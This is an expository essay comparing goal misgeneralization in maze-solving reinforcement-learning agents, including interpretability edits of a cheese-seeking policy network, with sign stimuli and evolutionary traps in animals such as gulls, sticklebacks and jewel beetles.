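In the earlier maze with the gem and the red line, shrinking the image had often left the agent little besides colour to go by. In the newer mazes, colour was at a disadvantage because a third of the goals were black, like the walls. The black goals don't explain the whole difference, since red and blue also have lower fitted strengths (4.5 and 4.8) than cross, ring and plus (8.9, 6.1 and 6.1). But diamond, at 3.5, is weaker than both red and blue, so whether colour or shape ranks higher depends on which colours and shapes the experimenter uses.

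Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training algorithm, so we don't know whether their saliencies would hold with others. They also trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many combinations of goals make up for this, which is reasonable for averages over many agents but less so for individual cases. Given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, a second agent trained on a red diamond might prefer diamonds.

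### A goal made of feature weights

In Brown and Young's model, an agent trained on a red cross has one weight for red and another for cross, but none for the combination. It goes to a blue cross because its weight for cross is high. The agent has no further goal that the blue cross fails to satisfy, so its choice is a mistake by the designer's standard but not by its own.

The real agents also seem to have placed some value on particular combinations of colour and shape. Brown and Young found the best fit an additive model could achieve by fitting the ten feature weights separately for every agent, which gave a mismatch of 0.125. Giving each agent a separate value for each of the 24 objects reduced the mismatch to 0.092. Probably little of that improvement comes from fitting noise, because each object's value rests on 2,300 episodes. A combination is still a visible feature of the picture,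 so this makes the cue more complex without adding a goal behind it.

It would have been hard for this experiment to detect such a goal, because a red cross in these mazes is only a colour and a shape that earned a reward in training. A key, by contrast, may turn out to be a picture of a key, or may not open the chest. An agent could in principle want the reward and treat the shape as evidence of where to find it. It would then be mistaken about the blue cross, and could discover this by touching one and earning nothing. But the test episode ended as soon as the agent reached either object, and the network received only the current image, so it could not have remembered the result. Testing an agent with a memory in a maze with several blue crosses could show whether it stops seeking them after reaching the first.

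## The cheese maze: looking inside for the target detector

Brown and Young had to infer what their agents valued from the objects the agents chose. In another maze, where the target was a piece of cheese, researchers searched the network for the signal that marks the target, then changed that signal and watched where the agent went.

### From a corner to a region

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, shown as a mouse, in randomly generated mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

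Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in the top right corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16. The wider the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. Once the region is wider than one square, going to the corner no longer guarantees a reward. An agent trained with a 5 × 5 region still has to find the cheese after reaching that region, so it needs a way to detect cheese as well as a habit of heading for the top right.

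In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent trained with the 5 × 5 region. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. Agents trained with regions one or two squares wide never pursued cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares.

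The same network therefore pursued the cheese in some mazes and passed it by in others. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would get the cheese. It was less likely to do so if the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line. The straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that wants cheese and can find its way, because only the number of steps affects how long the trip takes. Mini and colleagues took its influence as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it.

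That result is the least certain of the three. The two distances from the fork are strongly correlated, and Mini and colleagues were more confident about the number of steps. They also examined a dozen agents trained with other regions. The straight-line effect vanished in three of these and was slightly reversed in another, while the distance between cheese and corner mattered for every agent in the comparison.

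### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, called activations, and each number corresponds roughly to a patch of the maze. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, the pattern in 11 of the channels moved with it. Channel 55, for example, had positive values where the cheese was.

A channel can follow the cheese without influencing what the mouse does. To test for an influence, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Over 200 mazes, the replacement changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in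 both mazes, and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location. A finer measurement in 30 mazes supports this. Averaged over every square of a maze, replacements from mazes with the same cheese location changed the action probabilities by 0.88%, against 1.26% for replacements from random mazes. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. The cheese's location mattered only for the 11 channels that seemed to track it, and accounted for less than a third of their effect.

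### Moving the signal

Mini and colleagues then left the maze unchanged and set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese. In other cases it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path from the start to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

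$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here t is the number of steps and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at step i. For these measurements they removed the cheese from the maze so that it would not compete with the edit. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

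These are averages per step, so the chance of walking the whole path without a wrong step is much lower. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a direct path of ten steps about 1.3% of the time, or about 2.6% at 0.695. It would reach the target more often, because it can turn back after a wrong step.

Mini and colleagues found that editing seven of the channels made the mouse more likely to reach a target square at any distance from its usual route to the top right, but the edit succeeded less often when the square was further from that route. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

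### Subtracting the cheese

Another of their edits used the whole layer. With the mouse at its starting square, Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with the cheese in the maze and again without it. They called the difference the cheese vector:

$$v=A_{\text{cheese}}(\text{start})-A_{\text{none}}(\text{start})$$

They then subtracted v from the layer's activations at every step. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse substantially less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork.

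At the starting square, this has to happen. Subtracting v there leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the mouse must behave as if there were none. At any later square s, the result is

$$A_{\text{cheese}}(s)-v=A_{\text{none}}(s)+\big[A_{\text{cheese}}(s)-A_{\text{none}}(s)-v\big]$$

If the cheese adds the same amount to the layer wherever the mouse stands, the term in brackets is zero and the edit has the same effect as hiding the cheese. In several mazes the edited network behaved as it would have with no cheese present, but in a few it did not, so the cheese's contribution must depend partly on the mouse's position.

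A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese there was within about two squares of where it was in the first maze. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it did not change how often the mouse went for the cheese.

Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version of it that was open further up at the top right. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. In an example where they both added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

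### Where the cheese is, or where to go

A mouse with an edited channel 55 may walk to an empty square because it perceives the cheese there, or because the edit has given it a new destination. Mini and colleagues use both kinds of description. They call the channels goal representations and say their edits work through the network's "internal motivational API". But in an appendix they say that subtracting the cheese vector probably removes the ability to see cheese at a particular location.

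The cheese vector gives the better evidence for the perceptual description. Subtracting it reduced the mouse's interest in cheese only at the location where the cheese had been when the researchers computed the vector. This is what one would expect if the edit stopped the mouse from seeing cheese there. If the edit had reduced the value the mouse placed on cheese, the mouse should have lost interest in cheese everywhere. The failure of the opposite edit, adding the vector, also fits the perceptual description. A mouse that already sees the cheese clearly gains little from a stronger signal, whereas a mouse that wanted cheese more should make longer detours to get it. This second argument is weaker, because the mouse's desire for cheese could also have been at its maximum already.

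The mouse also tended to ignore the location edited into channel 55 when it was far from the route to the corner, just as it tended to ignore cheese in such places. This makes more sense if the edit supplied false information about the cheese, which the rest of the network processed as it would real information. If the edit had installed a new destination instead, there would be no obvious reason for the old preference for the corner to interfere.

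The case for calling the signal part of a goal rests on how the network uses it. A belief about where the cheese is could serve many purposes, such as avoiding the cheese or telling someone where it is. As far as anyone has shown, the mouse uses the signal only to approach. One can then argue that, for this network, wanting cheese consists of having a circuit that pulls the mouse towards wherever the signal is, and that moving the signal therefore changes the mouse's goal. On this view, looking for a motive separate from the circuit is a mistake, because any motive in a network has to consist of parts that are not motives themselves.

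This seems right about the circuit as a whole, but the edits changed only its input. The pull towards the signal was the same before and after. "The mouse now takes the cheese to be here" therefore describes the edit more precisely than "the mouse now wants to be here", although "takes" may credit the network with more than it has. The researchers also held the activation at its new value on every step, so nothing the mouse saw on arriving could have corrected it.

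### The cheese that the mouse passes

The channels also provide evidence about why the mouse walks past the cheese to the corner, the original failure. In CoinRun, jbkjr and Langosco could not tell whether the network's signal for the coin was weak in unfamiliar places or the later layers made little use of it. In the maze, channel 55 tracked the cheese even in places where the cheese had never been in training. When Mini and colleagues copied the cheese channels from another maze, the mouse went to the location of that maze's cheese if it was near the corner, but ignored it if it was far from the corner. This suggests that the network often detects the cheese but does not act on it, although a proper test would compare the strength of the signal in mazes where the mouse takes the cheese and mazes where it does not.

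A forum post on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, looked at the last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to an instruction to go up, right, down or left. These channels pointed along the route to the cheese when it was in the top right 5 × 5 squares, but often pointed to the top right when it was elsewhere. According to the post, some parts of the network push the mouse towards the cheese and others towards the corner, and the mouse makes whichever move gets the larger total push.

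The mistake therefore seems to arise between the middle of the network, which represents the cheese's location correctly, and the end, where the directions are wrong. This counts against the mouse failing to see the cheese, but it is less clear that the mouse prefers the corner. A late channel that points up and to the right could be giving correct directions to the corner or wrong directions to the cheese, and in training the corner and the cheese lay in nearly the same direction. The post describes the channels as failing in unfamiliar mazes, which suggests an error about the route. But the channels consistently point to one place, which would be unlikely if the agent were merely bad at finding routes.

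### A second use for the signal

If another part of the network also used the cheese channels, one edit could have two effects, and a researcher could check whether both were consistent with the cheese having moved. The critic is a candidate because it shares its visual layers with the actor. Editing channel 55 should then change the critic's forecast of reward in the same way as moving the cheese would.

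Unfortunately, the forecast can be accurate while depending little on where the cheese is. The reward for reaching it is 10, and each step of delay multiplies its present value by 0.999. Cheese is worth 9.95 at five steps and 9.51 at fifty, so a critic that gave the same forecast at every distance would make only small errors.

A more demanding test, which nobody appears to have run, would give the mouse a reason to avoid cheese. Suppose a lamp in some mazes means the cheese is poisoned, and the mouse learns to keep away from cheese when the lamp is on. A researcher then edits the cheese channels to mark an empty square. If the mouse approaches the square with the lamp off and avoids it with the lamp on, the signal represents where the cheese is, and something else determines whether the mouse approaches it. If the mouse avoids real poisoned cheese but still walks to the edited square, the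 signal is closer to a command to approach. The extra training could reorganise the network, so the researcher would have to find the channels again before editing them.

### A policy that can be read

Much of the difficulty so far comes from having to guess what a channel does. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoided this by training a policy in the form of a decision tree. Each branching point in such a tree compares one feature of the observation with a threshold, and the answer determines which branch to follow. The branches end in leaves, each of which specifies an action. For a tree of depth d, the policy is

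$$\pi(s)=\sum_{l=0}^{2^d-1}a_l\,L_l(s)$$

where a_l is the action at leaf l, and L_l(s) is 1 for the leaf that observation s leads to and 0 for all the others. A tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves, but it needs only five comparisons to choose an action.

Other researchers have usually trained a neural network and then built a decision tree to imitate it. The tree can behave differently from the network, and it may need around 1,000 nodes (branching points and leaves). Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly from rewards, so a person can read the actual rules that determine the actions. Their trees average about 50 nodes. Only the critic is still an ordinary neural network.

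*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a doctoral thesis (Marton, 2026), gives an example of detecting goal misgeneralization in DistShift, a small gridworld where the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The agent learned a tree of rules that solved the training layout, but reading the rules showed that it had not learned the general task of reaching the goal. It got stuck when the goal or the lava was moved. After it was retrained with both in random positions, it coped with the changes.

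A few rules could solve one layout without referring to the goal. Suppose a tree contained only the rule "go forward if the square ahead is free, otherwise turn right". If the goal happened to lie along the route this produces, the agent would reach it every time. Nothing in the tree would detect the goal, so the agent could not mistake anything else for it.

Whether the real agent had a wrong goal depends on how it got stuck. If it had moved to the old goal square and stayed there, it would have resembled the mouse in the corner. But it also got stuck when the lava moved. An agent competently heading for that square would have found a way round the lava, if there was one. The agent's stopping short is better explained by rules that fitted one route and no longer applied once the lava moved.

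Langosco and colleagues would count this as a failure of capability, because a single layout is not varied enough to teach robust skills. The "devices" in their gridworld test chose each move based only on the kind of square in front of them, and a short list of local rules is similar. The successful retraining does not show that the agent was capable in Shah and colleagues' sense, because learning the task in varied layouts may have taken as much training as starting from scratch.

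*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an older paper, also treats failure in a lava test as a problem of competence. It trains an agent to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then shifts the bridge up or down by one square, and presents this as a test of robustness to a changed environment. An agent can pass by sensing the lava as it goes or by following a route that keeps well away from it, and its goal is unchanged either way. The DistShift tree never learned the intended goal, as Marton and colleagues concluded. But goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent pursue some other goal, and there is little sign that the tree did.

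Even if we could read an agent's policy, we could not always tell whether the agent had misperceived its target or wanted something else. For example, the policy might be a decision tree with one rule, "if the goal is to the left, go left, otherwise go right". An engineer could make the agent run away from the goal by reversing the test, so that the tree treats a goal on the left as being on the right. She could instead swap the two actions. The first change looks like a fault in perception and the second like a change of goal, but both produce the tree "if the goal is to the left, go right, otherwise go left". The two changes would differ only if another part of the agent relied on the same test, because reversing the test would also affect that part, while swapping the actions would not.

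## Gulls, sticklebacks and beetles: goals that evolution tied to signs

Natural selection, rather than a designer, gave animals their targets, because animals that reached food, mates and their own eggs left more descendants. Researchers can't read an animal's policy as they can read a decision tree. But an animal uses the same eyes for many kinds of behaviour, so if it ignores a feature in one, researchers can check whether it uses that feature in another.

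Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, learned from his own mistake to check whether an animal that ignores a cue in one activity uses it in another. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) recalls that the males chased paper butterflies of every colour equally keenly, so for a long time he thought the species was colour-blind. But when the males looked for flowers to feed on, they strongly preferred yellow and blue. They could see colour but did not use it to choose what to chase.

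### Sign stimuli and releasing mechanisms

Tinbergen used the term "sign stimuli" for the few features of a situation that trigger an innate response. He attributed this response to an "innate releasing mechanism" in the animal's central nervous system that reacts only to those features. Some animals have also evolved structures or movements whose only function is to send such signs to their own species. Tinbergen and his colleague Konrad Lorenz called these releasers.

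Tinbergen concluded that each response has its own releasing mechanism, even when several responses concern the same object, so no single sign stands for "male" in everything a female stickleback does. The female of this small fish follows a male to his nest because she sees something red. Once inside, she lays her eggs because something hard trembles against the base of her tail. Tinbergen could take the male away at that point and still get the eggs by touching her there with a trembling glass rod.

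At about ten days old, nestling thrushes gape for food at almost any moving object more than 3 millimetres across if it is above eye level. When Tinbergen and a colleague lowered the same object below eye level, the nestlings looked at it but did not gape, so their senses were not what limited the response. A releasing mechanism is therefore more selective than the eye, but it is also narrower than a preference because it governs only one response.

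Tinbergen thought that only innate responses depend on such simple signs, and that trained animals react to the whole situation, down to minute details. But the trained pigeons pecked at a colour and ignored the shape that went with it, which suggests that the contrast is less sharp than he thought.

### Red bellies

A male stickleback in spring has a bright red throat and belly, and he defends a territory against other males. Tinbergen's group made two series of models to find out how males recognise a rival. One series was red underneath, and the other had the silvery colouring of females and of males outside the breeding season. Both included dead sticklebacks and crude dummies.

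The researchers put the models one at a time into more than 20 occupied territories, for a fixed period and in irregular order. Males attacked red-bellied models much more intensely, however crude they were, and mostly left alone the realistic models that had no red. In a second test, the researchers replaced a territory's owner with a model. Red models noticeably delayed a neighbour's invasion, while the others had almost no effect. Females followed only red models. A male that had grown up without ever seeing another stickleback reacted to the models in the same way. Tinbergen's 1948 account describes these differences in words and gives no counts.

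The sign depends on the position of the red and the fish's posture as well as on the colour itself. Models with a red back were much less effective than those with a red belly. The same model could provoke an attack when the experimenters held it head down, like a threatening male, and courtship when they held it head up, like a female ready to spawn.

Another researcher, Leiner, had reached the opposite conclusion about red. He found that females still followed males under light of a single colour, which hid the red, and he inferred that the red had no function. Tinbergen replied that signs add up. Let m be the animal's internal motivation, let e₁, e₂ and so on be the contributions of the separate signs, and let θ be a threshold. The animal responds if

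$$m+e_1+e_2+\dots\ \ge\ \theta$$

Suppose the red belly and the male's zigzag courtship dance each add 3 to a female's motivation, and she follows him if the total passes a threshold of 5. A female with a motivation of 3 reaches 9 in daylight and 6 when the red is invisible, so she follows either way. A female with a motivation of 1 reaches 7 in daylight but only 4 without the red, so she follows only in daylight. Leiner may have tested females with the higher motivation.

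This explains the conflict, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a failure to find any effect of red can be blamed on the other signs being too strong. Tinbergen's remedy was to compare responses with and without the red in animals of intermediate motivation. Later dummy experiments have still given mixed results, and in some of them territorial males attacked red-bellied dummies no more than plain ones. This may be partly because red has two effects. According to Tinbergen, it provokes a male on his own territory but frightens a male outside his territory, so attacks could increase or decrease depending on how secure the male feels.

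### What the gull chicks pecked at

Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red patch on their parent's yellow lower bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In the 1930s, Goethe showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural red patch and one with the patch painted yellow to match the bill. Two chicks taken from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two others, hatched in an incubator, also favoured the red patch. Chicks also pecked at cherries and red rubber shoe soles.

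Tinbergen's own experiment on the colour of the patch became a textbook classic. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* presents the work as showing that the red dot was necessary for pecking. That is too strong, since Goethe recorded 26 pecks at the unmarked head. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) also reports that in Tinbergen's original data, the chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. He later put this down to a flaw in his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other. He adjusted his figures to allow for this but never ran the corrected experiment.

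Ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions with replicas of the original models. Red did not rank first when they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had, but when they showed all the models equally often, it ranked first and the others kept their order. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although for decades it had rested on his judgement alone.

The chicks' interest in the red model had declined disproportionately because they had seen it so often. They may have learned that this bill gave no food, or they may have got used to it, as animals do with any repeated stimulus that has no consequences. One could find out by showing chicks two models equally often and letting only one deliver food. If interest in the unrewarding model fell much faster, the outcome of pecking would matter to the chicks as well as the sight of the bill.

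### Better than the real thing

In 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that, of the objects they had offered the chicks, a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip drew the most pecks, though it looked very little like a gull. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, found that chicks of a related species also peck at such a rod more than at a parent's bill. The rod is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object does.

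Ground-nesting herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese all respond more strongly to certain altered eggs than to their own. An oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant egg it cannot cover, even when a normal one lies nearby. Colour can also affect the response. In Tinbergen's tests, herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally, but with a red egg, a gull alternated between starting to sit on it and pecking at it, because the shape triggered sitting and the colour triggered pecking. If the gull managed to sit, it then responded to the feel of the egg instead of its colour.

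Adding up signs partly explains why an exaggerated cue can be more effective than a natural one. If thinness, redness and contrast each add to a chick's response, a rod with more of each will draw a stronger response than a real bill, provided the missing head reduces the response only a little. Brown and Young's maze agents were similar, since most of an object's value to them came from separate weights for colour and shape. But addition does not explain why the response keeps growing as a cue goes beyond its natural range, even though one might expect selection to have tuned the chick to the bills that feed it.

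### Peak shift, worked through

Psychologists found a comparable effect in trained animals, which they called peak shift. An animal is rewarded for responding to one stimulus but not to another that differs from it along a single dimension, such as size or the wavelength of light. After learning to respond only to the first, the animal responds most to a third stimulus, which lies beyond the rewarded one in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

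A standard explanation uses two curves. Suppose a bird gets food for pecking at a disc 10 centimetres across and nothing for pecking at one of 8. The reward creates a tendency to approach, which is strongest at 10 and spreads to similar sizes. The lack of reward creates a tendency to avoid, which is strongest at 8 and spreads in the same way. The bird's response to a disc of size x is the difference between them:

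$$N(x)=100\,e^{-(x-10)^2/8}-60\,e^{-(x-8)^2/8}$$

The heights of 100 and 60 and the width of the curves are arbitrary choices for the example.

| Size of disc (cm) | Approach | Avoidance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 9 | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 10 (rewarded) | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 11 | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 12 | 61 | 8 | 53 |
| 14 | 14 | 1 | 13 |

The maximum, about 70, is at 10.7 centimetres, a size the bird has never seen. The approach curve peaks at 10 centimetres and is flat there, so a slightly larger disc reduces approach by almost nothing. The avoidance curve is still falling steeply at that size, so the same small change reduces avoidance a good deal. Neither tendency peaks beyond 10 centimetres, and the bird has not learned that bigger discs are better.

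The bird's preference for the 10.7-centimetre disc comes from two things it learned about which discs brought food, though it could be mistaken for a liking for large discs. A bird that was simply unsure which discs brought food, and thought the larger one less likely to be the worthless kind, would make the same choice.

Peak shift has several gaps as an explanation of supernormal stimuli. In the example, the response has almost vanished at 14 centimetres, whereas a giant egg is far beyond the natural range. Only very broad curves would extend the effect that far. Subtraction also implies that a bird trained on both discs responds less at its peak (70) than a bird trained only on the rewarded disc (100). But in Hanson's 1959 study of peak shift, pigeons trained on both kinds of stimulus responded more at their shifted peak than pigeons trained only on the rewarded one.

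Peak shift is harder to apply to a newly hatched chick, which has had no training with either a rewarded or an unrewarded stimulus. Natural selection could stand in for training, with feeding parents as the rewarded stimulus, but it is unclear what the unrewarded one would be. Peak shift can explain a preference for an enlarged version of an existing feature, but exaggerating a gull's bill would never produce three white rings. Similarly, female least auklets, a species of seabird, prefer males with artificial crests, although the males of their species have none. Some researchers still regard supernormal responses and peak shift as essentially the same. Ross-Smith places them on a continuum, differing in how much they depend on experience.

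Tinbergen and Perdeck proposed that chicks preferred the rod because a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, so the red patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith's experiments gave this explanation little support. It also doesn't account for the white rings, or for the similar preferences of chicks whose parents have no red patch.

She found more evidence for a second idea, that the rod appeals to the chicks' existing food preferences. The chicks chose food that shared the rod's redness, thinness and stripes. If this is right, a chick pecking at the rod is responding to something that looks like food as well as like a parent, which makes it harder to say what the chick has mistaken the rod for.

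Her results could not rule out a third possibility, that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works. Selection acts only on responses to things that animals meet, and ancestral gull chicks never met striped rods, so their response to such rods could take any strength. Simple neural network models develop preferences of this kind without any adaptive reason. Different signs may have different explanations. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, which compares terns with herring gulls, attributes the chicks' response to movement to the general efficiency of the eye, but allows that feeding could explain some of their other preferences, such as the terns' strong response to blue.

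### When the surroundings change

Striped rods do no harm to gulls outside experiments. In an evolutionary trap, a change in the surroundings makes a once reliable cue misleading, and following it harms the animal. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) gives several examples. After laying their eggs on a beach, female sea turtles find their way back to the sea by the moonlight over the water, but bright hotels can draw them inland. Hummingbirds took the red insulators on American electric fences for flowers, and those that touched the wire died.

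A false cue can trap an animal without being exaggerated. The hotel light misleads the turtle because it comes from the wrong direction. But a trap is worse if the false cue is also supernormal, because the animal will then choose it over the real target even when both are present.

In the most famous trap, males of a large Australian jewel beetle try to mate with beer bottles. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw this in September 1981 while looking for insects near Dongara in Western Australia. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* explains that the males fly a metre or two above the ground, searching for females, which are bigger and cannot fly. The males Gwynne and Rentz found were on discarded "stubbies", squat brown bottles of about 370 millilitres. The two researchers then laid four stubbies on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles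 within 30 minutes, and six males mounted them in all. None left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his exposed genitals.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that males were attracted by the colour of the glass and the way small bumps on it reflected light. The female is golden brown and covered in dimples, which reflect light in a similar pattern. The bottles contained no beer, and the males ignored a wine bottle of a different brown. This is weak evidence, because the wine bottle differed from a stubby in several ways and nobody offered stubbies without bumps. Weir (2008), in *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879*, assigns the bottle beetle to that species instead of *J. bakewelli*, the name Gwynne and Rentz had used. The paper also mentions a male photographed on a piece of orange peel. This is another clue, because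 peel is dimpled and roughly the right colour but otherwise unlike a bottle or a beetle.

The test on open ground offered the males only bottles, so it shows that they accept bottles, but not that they prefer them to females. Testing for a preference would require a female nearby for comparison. The bottle may still be a supernormal stimulus, as popular accounts usually call it, since it is larger than a female.

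The harm to the species is also uncertain. KUNC reports, without giving a source, that Australian brewers learned their bottles were affecting the beetle population and switched to smooth glass, after which the males lost interest. Scientific American's *Ignobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* noted that nobody had studied the effect on the population.

### Three descriptions of the beetle

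A male on a stubby may have mistaken it for a female. He may want shiny brown dimpled things, in which case he has found an excellent one. Or he may have a response that such things trigger, and no goal that the bottle either meets or fails to meet. (Philosophers have argued over what such a signal is about mainly with the example of a frog that snaps at anything small and dark.)

Gwynne and Rentz took the first view and used the word "mistake" in the title of their note. Tinbergen (1960), in *Eidoppen zijn gevaarlijk*, a Dutch article on gulls, also called such responses mistakes and attributed them to the animal reacting to only a few features. The male beetle's behavior on the bottle supports this reading. He tries to copulate with it, as he would with a female, although copulating with glass is of no use to him.

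If the beetle has made a mistake, more information should be able to correct it. The digger wasp *Philanthus*, which hunts honeybees, seems to work this way. Tinbergen found that it will approach any moving object of about the right size, even a stick on a thread, and hover some 10 centimetres downwind for up to ten seconds. It seizes the object only if it smells of honeybee. When he gave a stick the scent of bees, the wasp seized it but did not sting it, probably because it felt wrong. The wasp gives up a false target when it fails the next test, whereas the beetle stays even with his body pressed against hard glass.

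But Tinbergen explained the wasp's behaviour as a chain of separate responses, each with its own trigger. On that account, the wasp leaves the stick because the next trigger is missing, without ever judging what the stick is. His best evidence was that a hunting wasp ignores the scent of a hidden bee less than 5 centimetres away. Yet it can smell a bee from a metre or more, and it uses scent to find a bee it has killed and lost. An animal that wanted bees and used everything it could sense to find them would follow the smell.

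The beetle's refusal to leave the bottle is weaker evidence about his goal than it seems. A male must hold on to mate, and if a successful mating is what normally makes him let go, a bottle can never supply the signal to stop. He would then hold on whether he mistook the bottle for a female, wanted dimpled brown things, or had no goal at all. Staying while ants bite him doesn't distinguish these cases either, unless males on real females let go when bitten.

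The orange peel fits the second description, because it resembles a female in little except colour and texture. It also fits the first, if the male recognises females by colour and texture alone. But a want for shiny brown things would have to be strangely limited, since males only mount such things, as far as anyone has reported. The butterflies that ignored colour when chasing females and sought it when feeding likewise had no general liking for yellow, and a female stickleback's interest in red ends once she is in the nest.

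Cases where two signs conflict favour the third description. Lorenz observed that a mother duck may run to rescue a duckling of another species because of its distress call, and then kill it when she sees its plumage. Neither mistaking the duckling for her own nor wanting to be rid of strange ducklings explains both acts. A change of mind at close range could explain them, but it would not explain why a hen rushes to a distress call coming from behind a screen, yet ignores her own chick struggling silently in full view under a glass dome. Each response seems to follow its own sign, without a shared idea of the chick that could be right or wrong.

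But the male beetle's behavior is more than a simple reflex. He searches from the air and steers to a bottle from wherever he is, which is purposeful enough to count as pursuing a goal under the definition that Langosco and colleagues apply to trained agents. His failure to tell a bottle from a female in practice also wouldn't prove that he can't perceive the difference. In Tinbergen's account, motivation adds to the effect of a stimulus, so a highly motivated animal can pass the threshold for responding to almost any object. He described a captive robin that mated with a dead companion, and warned that such a bird may discriminate very well when its drive is normal.

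### Animals that revise the sign

Learning from experience is better evidence of a goal beyond the cue than anything in the bottle story. Ross-Smith's naive chicks pecked at many kinds of object but quickly adjusted. In her tests with chicks from wild nests, flat cardboard-like models became less appealing as the chicks got older and heavier, while realistic heads became more appealing. She thought the sharp contrasts of a flat model might suit a hatchling's eyes, but also that older chicks had learned what their parents looked like. In yellow-legged gulls and others with a red patch, the size of the parent's patch may also contribute. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that chicks pecked more at a larger spot, and more still if their mothers had large spots, though inheritance could be involved as well as experience.

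Experience can make a male cichlid fish more selective about the signs that trigger courtship without changing those that trigger fighting. Seitz, whose work Tinbergen reviews, reared a male alone and found that it would court very simple models, such as a silvery ball. Males that had grown up among their own kind never courted a model, however accurate. But both kinds of male attacked the same crude dummies.

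The cue that a gull chick responds to changes as it learns, but the result, being fed, stays the same. This is some reason to say that the chick's goal is food and that the rod is a misleading sign of it, at least over the days in which the chick learns. It is a weaker reason to say so of any single peck, because a hatchling pecks at the rod before it has learned anything about where food comes from. There is no such reason to say that the cichlid's fighting has a goal beyond its cue, even over a lifetime.

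Nobody appears to have run the corresponding test on the beetle. A researcher could mark males, expose each one to bottles repeatedly, and then offer him a bottle and a female side by side. If he came to avoid bottles but still approached females, he could evidently tell them apart, and the failed matings would have changed what he approached. If he kept choosing the bottle after many failures, it would be hard to find evidence in his behaviour that he was seeking females rather than anything brown, shiny and dimpled.

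## The frog and the black speck: what a signal is about

The reports on the jewel beetle describe only the male's behaviour. Frogs snap at small moving things, edible or not, and researchers have also recorded the nerve signal that prey sets off in them. Philosophers have argued for decades about what that signal means.

### What the frog's eye responds to

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog chooses its food only by size and movement. It will leap at a dangled bit of meat, or at any small object that moves like an insect or a worm, but it will starve among insects that keep still.

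To find out what the eye contributes, they held a frog still in front of a grey metal hemisphere, moved objects across the inner surface with magnets, and recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerve. Nearly all the fibres belonged to one of four groups. One group responded to sharp edges, another to moving edges and a third to dimming. The fourth, the convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects.

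A convexity-detecting fibre fired when a dark disc entered its patch of the visual field, and it kept firing if the disc stopped there. It responded to the corner of a large dark square but not to the straight edge. It did not fire when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

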